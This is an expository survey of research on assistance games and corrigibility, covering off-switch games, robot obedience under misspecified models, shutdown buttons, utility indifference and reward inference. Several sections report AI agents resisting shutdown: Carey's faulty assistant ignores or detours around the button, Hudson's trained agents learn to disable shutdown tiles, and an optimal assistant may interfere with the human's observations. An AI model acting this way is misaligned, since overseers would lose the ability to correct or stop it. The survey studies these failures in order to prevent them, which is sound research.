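Garber and colleagues showed by counterexample that neither giving the human more information nor giving the assistant less always makes the assistant defer more.

To show what can happen with a better informed human, they change the file example so that there are three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
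| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose she sees only the first digit of her version number, and stops the code if it is 1 and lets it run if it is 2. The assistant always waits for her decision, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number instead, she stops the code on 1.0 and lets it run on 1.1 and 2.0. The assistant then runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

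The change in her decisions explains this. When she stopped everything on 1.0 and 1.1, waiting with type A code avoided a loss of 2 and gave up a gain of 1. Once she lets code run on 1.1, the loss happens whether or not the assistant waits, so waiting only gives up the gain. She benefits from the extra information and also from the assistant no longer waiting, since the average would be only 7/6 if it kept waiting.

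Garber and colleagues use a bug-fixing assistant to show the effect of giving the assistant less information. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the code is equally likely to contain few, some or many bugs. Trying to fix them all has these payoffs:

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

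An assistant that can tell all three cases apart asks when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many. The novice says yes, the expert says no, and the average payoff is 11/6, the best possible. If the assistant can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few bugs, and the average falls to 5/3, so the programmer is worse off because the assistant has less information. Making it always ask would lower the average further, to 3/2.

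Garber and colleagues also prove that letting the assistant send more possible messages sometimes makes it wait less. In their example, the assistant might see any of three things, two of them rare. With no way to report what it sees, it always waits. With two messages, it tells the human which rare case has come up, and in the common case it acts without asking. With three messages, it can report everything, and always waiting is optimal again. (With the printed payoffs, always waiting is tied for best in the two-message case, but raising one of the payoffs by half breaks the tie.) They also show that reducing what the human can say to the assistant sometimes makes the assistant wait less.

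### Whether the human loses anything

An optimal pair earns the human the highest average payoff by definition, so lost deference can't make her worse off by that measure. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff may not capture all her preferences. For example, she might want to be asked before someone runs code on her computer, and the file-deletion payoffs give that no weight. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice. Their examples show that these remedies can backfire, which disproves any general rule that they work, but give no reason to think that they usually backfire.

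Garber and colleagues consider a human who learns nothing from the assistant's choice to ask her. The counterexamples about information still hold, and giving such a human more information can even lower the payoff. In one small game, the average falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An assistant that could choose what she sees would then have a reason to keep her less informed. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with the human's observations, even when she plays optimally. The interference could still raise her payoff, but it would also make it harder for her to notice if the assistant was maximizing the wrong payoff.

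A designer who wants deference anyway can reward it separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds several safety objectives to an adapted version of this game, including a penalty for any first move that permanently removes future options. Deference then doesn't have to come from uncertainty about what the human wants. It can still lower the average payoff, as it would in the file-deletion game, where always waiting reduces it from 7/4 to 1.

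### Doubts about the decision theory

Neth extends his doubts about Good's theorem to the whole off-switch argument, which also assumes that the robot has reliable access to the human's preferences.

To maximise expected utility, the robot must put a precise probability on everything. Suppose the garage robot knows only that its owner's error rate is somewhere between 0 and 40%, and it judges each option by the worst case. With the original payoffs, waiting is worth 8 at best and 3.2 at worst, while acting is worth 4 whatever the error rate, so the robot acts. A robot that put the average error rate at 20% would value waiting at 5.6 and leave the decision to her. If 20% is about right, the cautious robot lowers her average payoff by 1.6 when it acts instead of waiting. Neth thinks designers might well want machines to be cautious in this way, because many people are.

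An agent might doubt its own updating because its computing power is limited. Neth adds that any physical system can malfunction, and an advanced one would presumably know this about itself.

A robot can fail to learn what people want because it mishears a "yes", or because people lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves. A robot designed never to expect deception would do badly at tasks such as playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players often break promises, and few people would trust it with anything important.

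Neth accepts that not deferring can be reasonable if the robot's prior is reasonable. But he objects that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to get the reward function exactly right. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, and he sees no reason to expect that to be easier. He uses Russell's example of a robot that is confident about a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky permanently orange. If the robot gives enough weight to the chance of misunderstanding people's answer, it goes ahead without asking.

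Neth argues that misleading signals are too common for anyone to assume that such cases will be rare, and that even one could be irreversible. He sees a dilemma for anyone who wants a proof of safety, because strong assumptions about the machine give strong guarantees that may not apply to real machines, while weak assumptions apply widely but prove little. He also concedes that nothing in current designs such as the transformer obviously corresponds to a decision rule like maximising expected utility. This weakens his specific predictions about machine behaviour and the original guarantee equally.

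### More than one assistant

In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop study two robots that each choose between two actions, α and β, or ask a human to choose for them. The human chooses the best available outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. They call the game corrigible if both robots ask the human in its only Nash equilibrium.

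In one of their examples, the robots share a payoff but are unsure which of two games they are in. In one game, they get the highest payoff, 4, if robot 1 does α and robot 2 does β. In the other, the actions are reversed. If both do α, they get 3 in either game. If both ask, they get 4 when the human chooses well, which happens with probability *p*, and 1 when she doesn't, for an average of 1 + 3*p*. When the two games are equally likely, asking is therefore better if *p* is above 2/3, and it is then the only equilibrium. Below 2/3, the robots stop asking and the human is better off on average, much as with a single robot.

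Dable-Heath and colleagues found a stranger result when each robot's best action may depend on what the other does. They computed the equilibria for robots that are unsure whether they are in a game with an obvious best action for each or in one like rock-paper-scissors, where no fixed pair of actions is stable. For some beliefs about which game they are in, the robots ask the human less often as she becomes more rational. Unlike in the single-robot game, another robot is responding to each robot's choice. Whether the lost oversight harms the human depends on which robot's payoffs match hers, because the robots' interests conflict in the second game.

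They also consider a robot that defends a computer network against an attacker and can consult a human who has seen the attacker's move. If she is fully rational and on the robot's side, the robot has a reason to ask whenever it is unsure which action is better. If she answers at random, the robot never strictly prefers to ask. The attacker in this model doesn't know the human is there. An attacker who did know might try to mislead her, and the robot would then have less reason to trust her answer.

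## Errors in the prior and the reward function

In several of the earlier games, the human gained when the assistant disobeyed her, because its beliefs were sound. An assistant with unsound beliefs does the same calculation but gets a bad answer. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied both cases in a game they call a supervision POMDP. In each round, a person orders the robot to do something, and the robot then does whatever it expects to be best for her. She knows θ but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot learns about θ only from her orders.

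They track two quantities. Obedience is the probability that the robot does what she ordered. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward she gets, on average, from the robot's choice than from the action she ordered:

$$\text{autonomy advantage} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s, a; \theta) - r(s, o; \theta)\big]$$

Here *o* is her order and *a* is what the robot does. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of exactly 0.

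### Why a correct model beats blind obedience

Suppose the person in the earlier example prefers coffee to tea. Coffee is worth 1 to her and tea is worth 0. With β = 1, she orders coffee on 73% of mornings and tea, by mistake, on the rest. A robot that always obeys her gets an average reward of 0.73 per morning.

With the correct human model and even prior odds on the two drinks, the robot obeys her first order. If she orders coffee twice and then tea, the robot's probability that she prefers coffee is 73% on the third morning, so it makes coffee. Over many mornings it becomes almost certain that she prefers coffee and always makes it, which earns 1. Its autonomy advantage approaches 0.27, and its obedience falls to 73%.

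Milli and colleagues prove that an optimal robot's advantage over an obedient one is never negative, because the robot can always follow the order and departs from it only when it expects to gain. It obeys every order only if the human never errs. When people err more, the robot can gain more by departing from their orders, but each order is weaker evidence of what they want. With β = 0.5, the coffee drinker orders correctly only 62% of the time, so the long-run advantage is 0.38.

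The proof assumes that the robot has the correct posterior. Suppose the robot's prior is that 90% of people prefer coffee. A new owner's first order is for tea. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she prefers coffee is still

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.27}{0.9 \times 0.27 + 0.1 \times 0.73} \approx 0.77$$

so the robot makes her coffee. This is the right choice if the 90% is accurate. If half of the people who use the robot actually prefer tea, the order was right 73% of the time, and overriding it loses 0.46 on average.

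This kind of error fades with repeated orders. If orders for tea outnumber orders for coffee by three, that is enough to outweigh a 90% prior against tea, and a difference of 14 is enough to outweigh a prior that gives tea a one-in-a-million chance. But if the robot gives tea a probability of zero, no number of orders will raise it. Later orders also don't help if the first decision is irreversible.

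Milli and colleagues also consider a robot that ignores the prior and acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the orders so far most probable. This robot makes tea for the new owner. They prove that it obeys a person's first order whenever some robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. Its choices also don't depend on how much noise it assumes in her orders. It performs worse than the optimal robot when the prior is right, but it favors obedience at the start.

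### Missing and extra features

As in the navigation experiment, θ is a list of weights on features, which here are properties of an action that the person might care about. If the designer leaves out a feature that the person does care about, the reward space does not contain the true reward.

Suppose the coffee drinker never errs. She wants tea on mornings when her throat is sore, which happens 27% of the time, and coffee otherwise. Her orders look just like those of the person who wanted coffee every day and sometimes misspoke. A robot with no feature for sore throats can only attribute the tea orders to mistakes, so it eventually makes coffee every morning. It earns an average reward of 0.73, while a blindly obedient robot would earn 1, so the autonomy advantage is now −0.27.

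An extra feature does much less harm. If the robot allows for sore throats and they make no difference, it will take some mistaken tea orders seriously for a while. Eventually it learns that the weight on sore throats is zero, and then it does as well as if it had never considered them.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 10 actions and 10 features. They drew θ and the features of each action at random from normal distributions, and gave the human a noise level of 2 (β = 0.5 in the form used here). The robot acted on the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ. When its model had the correct features, its advantage was positive and rose towards the maximum, while its obedience fell until it followed only the best orders. When the model was missing features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative. When the model had extra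 features, the robot was more obedient than with the correct model, and its advantage was still positive.

Missing features reduce obedience, as a simple case shows. Suppose the robot can make any of ten drinks and thinks that only strength matters. The strongest drink is best if the weight on strength is positive, and the weakest is best if it is negative. None of the other eight is best for any θ, so the robot will never make one of them, even if the person orders it every day. Each added feature gives the robot more ways to make sense of an order.

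Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features. The advice is sensible, but it only covers features that somebody has thought of. The simulations are good evidence of the effect's direction but not of its size in practice, because they give every feature the same importance on average. In the garage, a robot whose model left out sentimental value could still be right about nearly every box.

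### Ten orders as a test

The robot can sometimes detect that it is missing features. Milli and colleagues have it obey all of its first ten orders, as a burn-in period. For each order, it also works out what it would have done if that order had been its first. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always agree with a first order. So if the share of agreements falls below a threshold close to 1, the robot concludes that its reward space is wrong and obeys every order from then on. Otherwise it starts using its own judgement.

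In the simulations, this robot did better than the one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The test detects orders that make no sense under any θ. The robot that considers only strength would soon fail, because people often order drinks of medium strength. The robot that doesn't know about sore throats would get a perfect score, because an order for coffee makes sense if she prefers coffee, and an order for tea makes sense if she prefers tea. Its error shows up only in the pattern of orders over many mornings, which the test doesn't examine.

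Even in the simulated setting, the test can't detect a single missing feature. With ten actions and nine randomly drawn features, each action is almost surely the best one for some θ, so every order looks rational on its own. Missing one feature out of ten probably does little harm there, but a robot could pass the test for the same reason when the missing feature is the one that matters most.

### A sign error in the reward function

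Carey uses a version of the same game to study a different mistake, a bug in the reward function itself. The assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the gamble is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and gives an order, and the assistant assumes she errs less than 1% of the time.

With probability 0.1, the assistant's reward function has a plus where the minus should be, so it values the gamble at 2 + 52θ. This faulty assistant is just as unsure of θ as a working one, but it thinks the gamble is worth either 2 or 54, and both are better than 1. It gambles whatever she orders. Even if she gives the best possible orders, the results are:

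| Assistant | θ | Probability | Action | Reward | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working | 0 | 0.45 | Gamble | 2 | 0.90 |
| Working | 1 | 0.45 | Safe | 1 | 0.45 |
| Faulty | 0 | 0.05 | Gamble | 2 | 0.10 |
| Faulty | 1 | 0.05 | Gamble | −50 | −2.50 |

The total is −1.05, so she would be better off without an assistant. One case in twenty outweighs all the others.

She could also have a button that orders the assistant to shut down after it has chosen the gamble but before the gamble takes effect. Shutting down is worth 0. As in the 100-round game, the assistant decides whether to follow her order. The working assistant would obey. The faulty one treats the order as evidence about θ, but 2 and 54 are both better than 0, so it continues with the gamble and the total stays at −1.05.

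The off-switch theorem doesn't help here, because the faulty assistant is certain that the gamble is good and uncertain only about how good it is.

A badly wrong prior can have a similar effect. Suppose the assistant has the right reward function but gives θ = 1 too low a prior probability, and assumes that she picks an order at random 1% of the time. If that prior is below about 1 in 10,000, the assistant will still gamble after she orders the safe action. The button helps in this case, because her order to shut down is further evidence that θ = 1, and the assistant will obey it unless its prior for θ = 1 was below about 1 in 1.5 million. With the sign error, no amount of evidence about θ would make the assistant obey.

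### Forcing the assistant to stop

The obvious remedy is to take the decision away from the assistant, and in Carey's next game the designers have hard-coded the assistant to shut down whenever the human orders it to. She can order the safe action first and then order a shutdown if the assistant gambles anyway. The working assistant earns 1 and the faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. She can raise the average to 1.45 by ordering the gamble when θ = 0 and letting the assistant proceed.

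This works until the assistant finds a route to the gamble that avoids the point where the button works. The faulty assistant takes that route if it carries no penalty, because there is a small chance she will press the button by mistake. The total is then −1.05 again.

The assistant's motive for the detour is weak. It believes she shares its faulty view of the gamble, so it expects her to stop it less than 1% of the time. Its expected loss is therefore at most 1% of 54, or 0.54. If the detour lowered its reward by more than that, it would risk the button, and she would avoid a loss of 50. Good locks could therefore help a lot in this game, but only on the routes the designers know about.

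Designers might instead try to change the assistant's incentives. Carey first gives it a reward of 100 for shutting down, which is more than it could get from the gamble under either reward function. The faulty assistant now shuts down, but so does the working one, and the human's total is 0.

A more careful version is utility indifference, which gives the assistant a reward for shutting down that exactly equals what it would have expected from continuing. Carey calculates this reward at the point where the button works. The button then gives the assistant no reason to prefer either route, so its choice depends on any other difference between them. If the detour lowers its reward by 0.01, it goes past the button and she can stop it, but if the detour raises its reward by 0.01, it avoids the button and she may lose 50. Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss, since the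 assistant might find another use for the materials or computing power that the button takes up.

One could set the payment so that the assistant is indifferent between the two routes as well, but then its reward doesn't determine which one it takes. Having it defer to the human when there is a tie doesn't solve this. As Carey notes, it would be indifferent whenever shutdown was possible, so it would defer every time, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

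The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes an alternative in which the agent acts as if shutdown will never happen, and says this is equivalent to indifference in a certain sense. This alternative has the same problem in Carey's game. An assistant that ignores the button has no reason to avoid it, but will still take a detour for a gain of 0.01.

Carey compares these results with four requirements that Soares and colleagues set specifically for an agent with a shutdown button. The assistant violates each of them in at least one game:

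| Game | Faulty assistant when θ = 1 | Human's best total | Requirement violated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No button | Gambles | −1.05 | – |
| Button, assistant decides | Ignores the order | −1.05 | Shut down when someone presses the button |
| Forced shutdown | Shuts down | 1.45 | None |
| Forced shutdown, free detour | Takes the detour | −1.05 | Don't prevent the press; create only obedient agents |
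| 100 for shutting down | Shuts down | 0 | Don't press the button yourself |
| Indifference, detour costs 0.01 | Shuts down | At least 0.9 | None |
| Indifference, detour gains 0.01 | Takes the detour | −1.05 | Don't prevent the press; create only obedient agents |

The requirement about other agents applies because the detour can also represent an assistant that removes its own ability to shut down and so becomes an agent without a button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) also includes Soares and colleagues' requirement that the agent otherwise pursue its normal objective. The working assistant that shuts down for a reward of 100 violates this requirement too.

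Carey's indifference scheme is deliberately naive, and researchers have tried to improve on it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a method called causal indifference, in which the agent has no reason to influence the instruction but prepares for every instruction it might get. This gives the agent a reason not to create other agents that disobey, but it still has no reason to make sure that the human knows enough to give the right instruction. When the paper was written, no algorithm had given agents the right incentives in every plausible toy example.

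### The same fixes in trained agents

Carey's results come from calculation, while Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, trained small neural networks on a similar problem. An agent on a grid gets a reward of 32 for reaching a goal, discounted for delay. On the way, it must cross a tile that has a 90% chance of requesting shutdown, but it can first press a button that disables the tile. A second tile stands for an unauthorised shutdown request, which the agent may disable. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times.

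Ordinary agents nearly always refused to shut down. When both tiles were active, agents that couldn't refuse learned to press the disabling button in 62.5% of runs and accepted shutdown in 0%. When only the authorised tile was active, they learned to press the button in 79.7% of runs and accepted shutdown in 1.6%. This is the detour from Carey's game, and the agents learned it without being designed to look for it. However, Hudson had started the training with example routes that included the buttons, which probably made the detour easier to learn.

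Rewarding shutdown barely helped. With a reward of 128, four times the value of the goal, agents accepted shutdown in only 9.4% of runs. In theory, they should have kept stepping back onto the tile until this triggered a shutdown request, but they never learned to. In a second experiment, agents did learn similar behavior. They collected fruit, and picking certain fruits triggered a change to their goal. When the reward for accepting the change was large, they often ignored a ripe fruit next to them and went after one that would trigger the change.

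These agents had fixed objectives and weren't trying to learn what anyone wanted. The experiments therefore support Carey's claims about what an agent with the wrong objective does when designers force it to stop or reward it for stopping, but they don't test how such an objective could arise in an assistance game.

Hudson's own solution gives the agent a way to refuse shutdown without losing reward, so it has no reason to give up reward to prevent shutdown in another way. It then rewards each action by the total the agent would expect if it refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Agents trained this way accepted shutdown in about 90% of runs, which is as often as the tile signaled it. But the method works only if every other way of preventing shutdown reduces the agent's reward. In Carey's last game, the detour gains the assistant 0.01, so the assistant would still take it.

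### One small module

The designers of the faulty assistant could have made it uncertain about the sign as well. Suppose it gives the correct reward function a probability of only 1% and assumes that the human picks an order at random 1% of the time. One order for the safe action then raises the probability of the correct reward function to about 50%, and the assistant obeys. This small amount of doubt protects only against the sign error. Carey points out that an assistant would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Real designers could only approximate this, and each approximation could contain a bug too.

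Carey's objection to the burn-in test is an example. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the assistant's software represents both as the same action. The assistant predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the test. Once it starts acting on its own, it always takes the bad action. If the good action was to shut down, it will ignore that order forever. The test compares her orders with the assistant's predictions, so it can't detect an error that affects both in the same way.

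Carey argues that a shutdown button, as a last resort, should depend on one small module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides the assistant, rather than on the prior, the reward function and the classification of actions all being right. The module's code should be simple enough to verify rigorously. The rest of the assistant should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if much else about the assistant is wrong.

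*New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Carey's work, also argues for extra lines of defence even when a system learns its objective. It notes that Carey used the CIRL framework to state the problem. Carey thinks the framework could describe a system that meets these conditions, but gives no example of one.

The override is easier to provide than the incentives to leave the module alone, which have to come from the rest of the assistant, and that may be faulty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes supplying these incentives separately. It gives deference and access to the switch strict priority over the task reward, so a mistaken task reward can't outweigh them. A gain of 0.01 would no longer justify the detour, provided the designers have specified the safety terms correctly and the assistant recognises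 the detour as a loss of access.

Carey and Everitt prove a result that depends less on the assistant's beliefs. They consider an assistant with three properties:

- It shuts down completely whenever the human asks, along with any agents it has created.
- It ensures that she asks whenever continuing would be worse for her than shutting down.
- It never puts her in a position where shutting it down would leave her worse off than some neutral level.

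On average, such an assistant leaves her no worse off than that neutral level. The proof doesn't depend on the assistant's prior or reward function, because all three conditions concern its behavior. The third condition rules out an assistant that makes itself indispensable and so never receives the order. The forced-shutdown game without a detour meets all three conditions if she gives sensible orders. But the result doesn't show how to build an assistant that behaves this way, and it requires someone to supervise the assistant constantly.

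### Whether this counts against assistance games

In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, the forum post that set out the 100-round game, the post's second author defends CIRL against Carey. The second author accepts that misspecification is a real problem but replies that every method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. They add that, to their knowledge, Hadfield-Menell and the other creators of CIRL never believed it solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions.

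*The Off-Switch Game* left errors in the robot's model to later work. Three of its four authors helped write *Should Robots be Obedient?* in the same year, in which Milli and colleagues warn that with a wrong model, "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret". Clark (2026) also treats the result of *The Off-Switch Game* as conditional. In *The Veto Variable*, he argues that an agent that considers its goal settled has a reason to weaken people's power to override it. He exempts agents that are uncertain about their goals only if their uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational.

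That every method can fail is a weaker defence, because a designer can use more than one. Let *q* be the probability of the sign error in Carey's game, and let *f* be the probability that a forced shutdown fails when the human needs it. With the best orders, her average total is

$$1.5 - 0.5q - 25qf$$

Without a forced shutdown, *f* is 1, and she is better off with the assistant only if *q* is below about 6%. When *q* is 0.1, adding a module that fails one time in ten raises the total from −1.05 to 1.2. An unreliable module is therefore worth having, as long as its failures are independent of the assistant's. The free detour violates that condition because the faulty assistant avoids the module whenever the human needs it, so *f* is 1 again.

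## Errors in the model of the human

A robot can learn the wrong reward if its model of how people choose is inaccurate, even when its reward space includes the true reward and its prior is sensible. Suppose a woman presses the left button on an office drinks machine and gets tea. Her robot, which will fetch her next drink, has to work out whether she prefers tea or coffee.

With even prior odds and the Boltzmann model from earlier (β = 1), a robot that assumes she knows what the buttons do becomes 73% confident after the press that she prefers tea, while a robot that assumes she has mixed them up becomes 73% confident that she prefers coffee. A robot that considers the two assumptions equally likely learns nothing about her preference from the press.

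Every model of a human is wrong to some extent. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences relate to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and decision science. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people are noisily optimal, that they are neutral about risk, and that each extra day of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same fraction. Behavioural research suggests that people are often sensitive to risk, and that the first few days of delay matter more to them than later ones.

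### Why watching for longer may not help

In the drinks example, more observation would help, because the woman will taste the tea and may switch buttons. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that, in general, observing an agent's behavior isn't enough to determine its preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with a reward function R and a planner p, which represents how she turns what she wants into actions, including her biases. Together these produce her policy π, so p(R) = π. They suppose that the observer already knows π and can therefore predict what she would do in every situation. Even then, every possible reward function fits her behavior, because each can be combined with a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

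An assistant in this position also can't guarantee low regret by choosing a cautious policy. For any policy it follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Any explanation that predicts her behaviour has to contain the information in π, so the shortest ones add almost nothing to it. At least three absurd explanations do this, and a fourth is about as short as the true one:

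| What she wants | How she chooses | What this implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (every reward is 0) | She follows π regardless | Nobody can help or harm her |
| 1 for whatever π does, otherwise 0 | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Every slip is deliberate |
| −1 for whatever π does, otherwise 0 | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Everything she does is a mistake |
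| The exact opposite of her true reward, −R | She plans as if the signs were reversed | A good assistant would work against her |

To get the last explanation, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function and then plans as *p* would. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The two explanations make identical predictions, and one is longer only by the code for two minus signs. An observer therefore can't distinguish a person's wishes from their opposite by preferring the simpler explanation.

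Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and a full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this claim about length as a conjecture, but the problem with reversed wishes doesn't depend on it.

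They conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. In an assistance game, such assumptions enter through the prior and the human model. The theorem therefore means that designers can't derive the human model from data alone, but it doesn't refute the game. Even weak assumptions can rule out a lot. For example, if people get what they want more often than chance would allow, their wishes can't be the reverse of what they seem, though every slip could still be deliberate.

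### How much a small error matters

The human model will never be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. Steinhardt and Evans discussed this problem in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and later work has tried to measure it.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) constructs small biases, chosen to be as harmful as possible, that make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. It also identifies assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. If those assumptions hold, work on better human models will make reward inference more accurate.

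Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, doubt that the assumptions usually hold, and object to measuring errors by the ordinary distance between two reward functions. If coffee has a reward of 0, rewards of 1 and 100 for tea are far apart by that measure, although both describe someone who prefers tea. Rewards of 0.01 and -0.01 for tea are very close, although they describe opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance between 0 and 1 that is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

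Let *f*(R) be the policy that the robot expects from someone with reward function R, and *g*(R) the policy that such a person actually follows. The robot looks for a reward function whose expected policy matches what it sees. The main condition for tolerating the error is that

$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \leq \varepsilon$$

for every pair of reward functions. In words, whenever the robot would mistake R₂ for R₁, the two must be at most ε apart. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors the common human models tolerate, and conclude that very mild ones can lead to very large errors in the reward.

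A small error in predicting a person's choices can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose people press the left button slightly more often, whatever it dispenses. A woman who would choose coffee 51% of the time if button position had no effect chooses tea 51% of the time when tea is on the left. A robot that doesn't know about the bias infers that she prefers tea. Its prediction was off by only two percentage points, but the error in the reward is 1, the largest possible, because the ranking is reversed. The consequences are still minor. With β = 1, she values coffee only 0.04 more than tea, and a distance based on rankings doesn't reflect the size of that difference.

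Other errors do more harm. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person on a grid who looks only a few steps ahead. She walks to a reward at the bottom because she can't see the one at the top. A robot that assumes a Boltzmann-rational human concludes that the top reward can't be much better, even if it is. In simulations with random decision problems and a driving task, always assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the robot had the right model, some kinds of irrationality even helped it learn. Skalse and Abate note that the same paper found smaller errors when the model was less misspecified. The theory therefore establishes how large the errors can get, and the simulations give some reason to expect that improving the human model is worthwhile.

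The robot can also be wrong about what the person was able to choose, which is the subject of *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). Suppose the machine has run out of coffee, and the woman takes tea five mornings in a row. A robot that thinks coffee was available becomes more than 99% sure that she prefers tea. Skalse and Abate cite the 2021 paper as evidence that such errors are sometimes catastrophic.

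### People who are still learning what they like

A person choosing among four new blends of coffee doesn't know her θ yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how to help someone in this position. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown average payoff. In the assistive version, the human asks for an option, the robot decides which one she gets, and she sees the payoff. The robot sees only her requests and its own choices.

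In the experiments, there were four options and 50 rounds. Each option paid 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise 0, and all probabilities were equally likely beforehand. Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to assist each of several simulated people. They also trained one to assist someone who already knows the best option and only sometimes slips, which is the usual assumption in reward learning. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance:

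| How the human learns | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes she already knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the option with the best record, with occasional random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a payoff of 1, switches after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could plausibly be good, with noise (UCL) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
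| Near-optimal learning (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the correct model, assistance helped every kind of learner except the near-optimal one, whose loss Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training of the robot. When the robot ignored the person's learning, people did worse than without assistance in all but one case. The robot was also overconfident, and for three of the five kinds of learner, its estimate of the payoffs was worse after five requests than at the start.

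Suppose there are two blends. The familiar one satisfies the woman half the time. The new one would satisfy her 80% of the time, but her first cup disappoints her. She always asks for the blend with the best record so far, so she goes back to the familiar one. Her robot serves whatever she has requested most often or, in a tie, most recently. With someone who knows what she likes, a robot following this rule soon settles on the right drink. Here, each request for the familiar blend reinforces the robot's choice, and she never tries the new one again. A robot that modeled her as still learning would sometimes serve her the new blend, less and less often, so that she could form a fair opinion of it. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot following this kind of plan eventually gets her the best option nearly all the time, provided that the option with the best record is always her most frequent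 request.

The person who stays with an option after a payoff of 1 and switches after a 0 learns poorly on her own, because she leaves good options after one bad result. But the robot can infer the last payoff from her next request, so it can use any strategy available to someone who saw the payoffs directly. With the robot's help, her regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Someone who learns well but whose requests reveal little about the payoffs can be harder to help.

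A robot designed to help people who are still learning can lower their reward if its model of how they learn is wrong. The robot trained for the near-optimal learner lowered the reward of five of the six simulated people, including the one who had no need to learn. The robot trained for the learner in the top row of the table helped all four of the weaker learners, so some human models seem to be safer guesses than others. The simulated people were short computer programs, and only what they had learned carried over between rounds. The results are good evidence that ignoring learning can do harm, but it's unclear how often it would with real people.

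### People without a single utility function

The bandit study assumes that the coffee drinker has a fixed θ that she hasn't discovered yet. A deeper objection is that human preferences may not take the form of a fixed θ at all.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people who find some options incomparable. Suppose a woman judges flats by quiet and convenience, and has no fixed rate for trading one for the other. Flat A scores 9 for quiet and 3 for convenience, while flat B scores 3 for quiet and 9 for convenience. If she has to choose, she picks A about half the time. If the landlord of A then installs slightly better windows, she certainly prefers the improved flat to the old one, but she still picks it over B only about half the time.

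No single utility function with random noise fits these choices. If she is evenly split between A and B, the two must have equal value. By the same reasoning, the improved flat must equal B, and therefore the old A, but she always prefers it to the old A. A robot that assumes a single utility function must treat some of her choices as errors. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will appear irrational in this way. As in the off-switch game, the robot has less reason to defer to someone it thinks makes mistakes, even though the apparent mistakes here come from the way it asked the question.

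In RLHF, developers commonly ask people to pick the better of two answers without letting them say that the answers are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people leave incomparable answers unranked and inferring several utility functions from their responses. In a simulated example, their method used 100 choices to recover the rankings given by two hidden utility functions.

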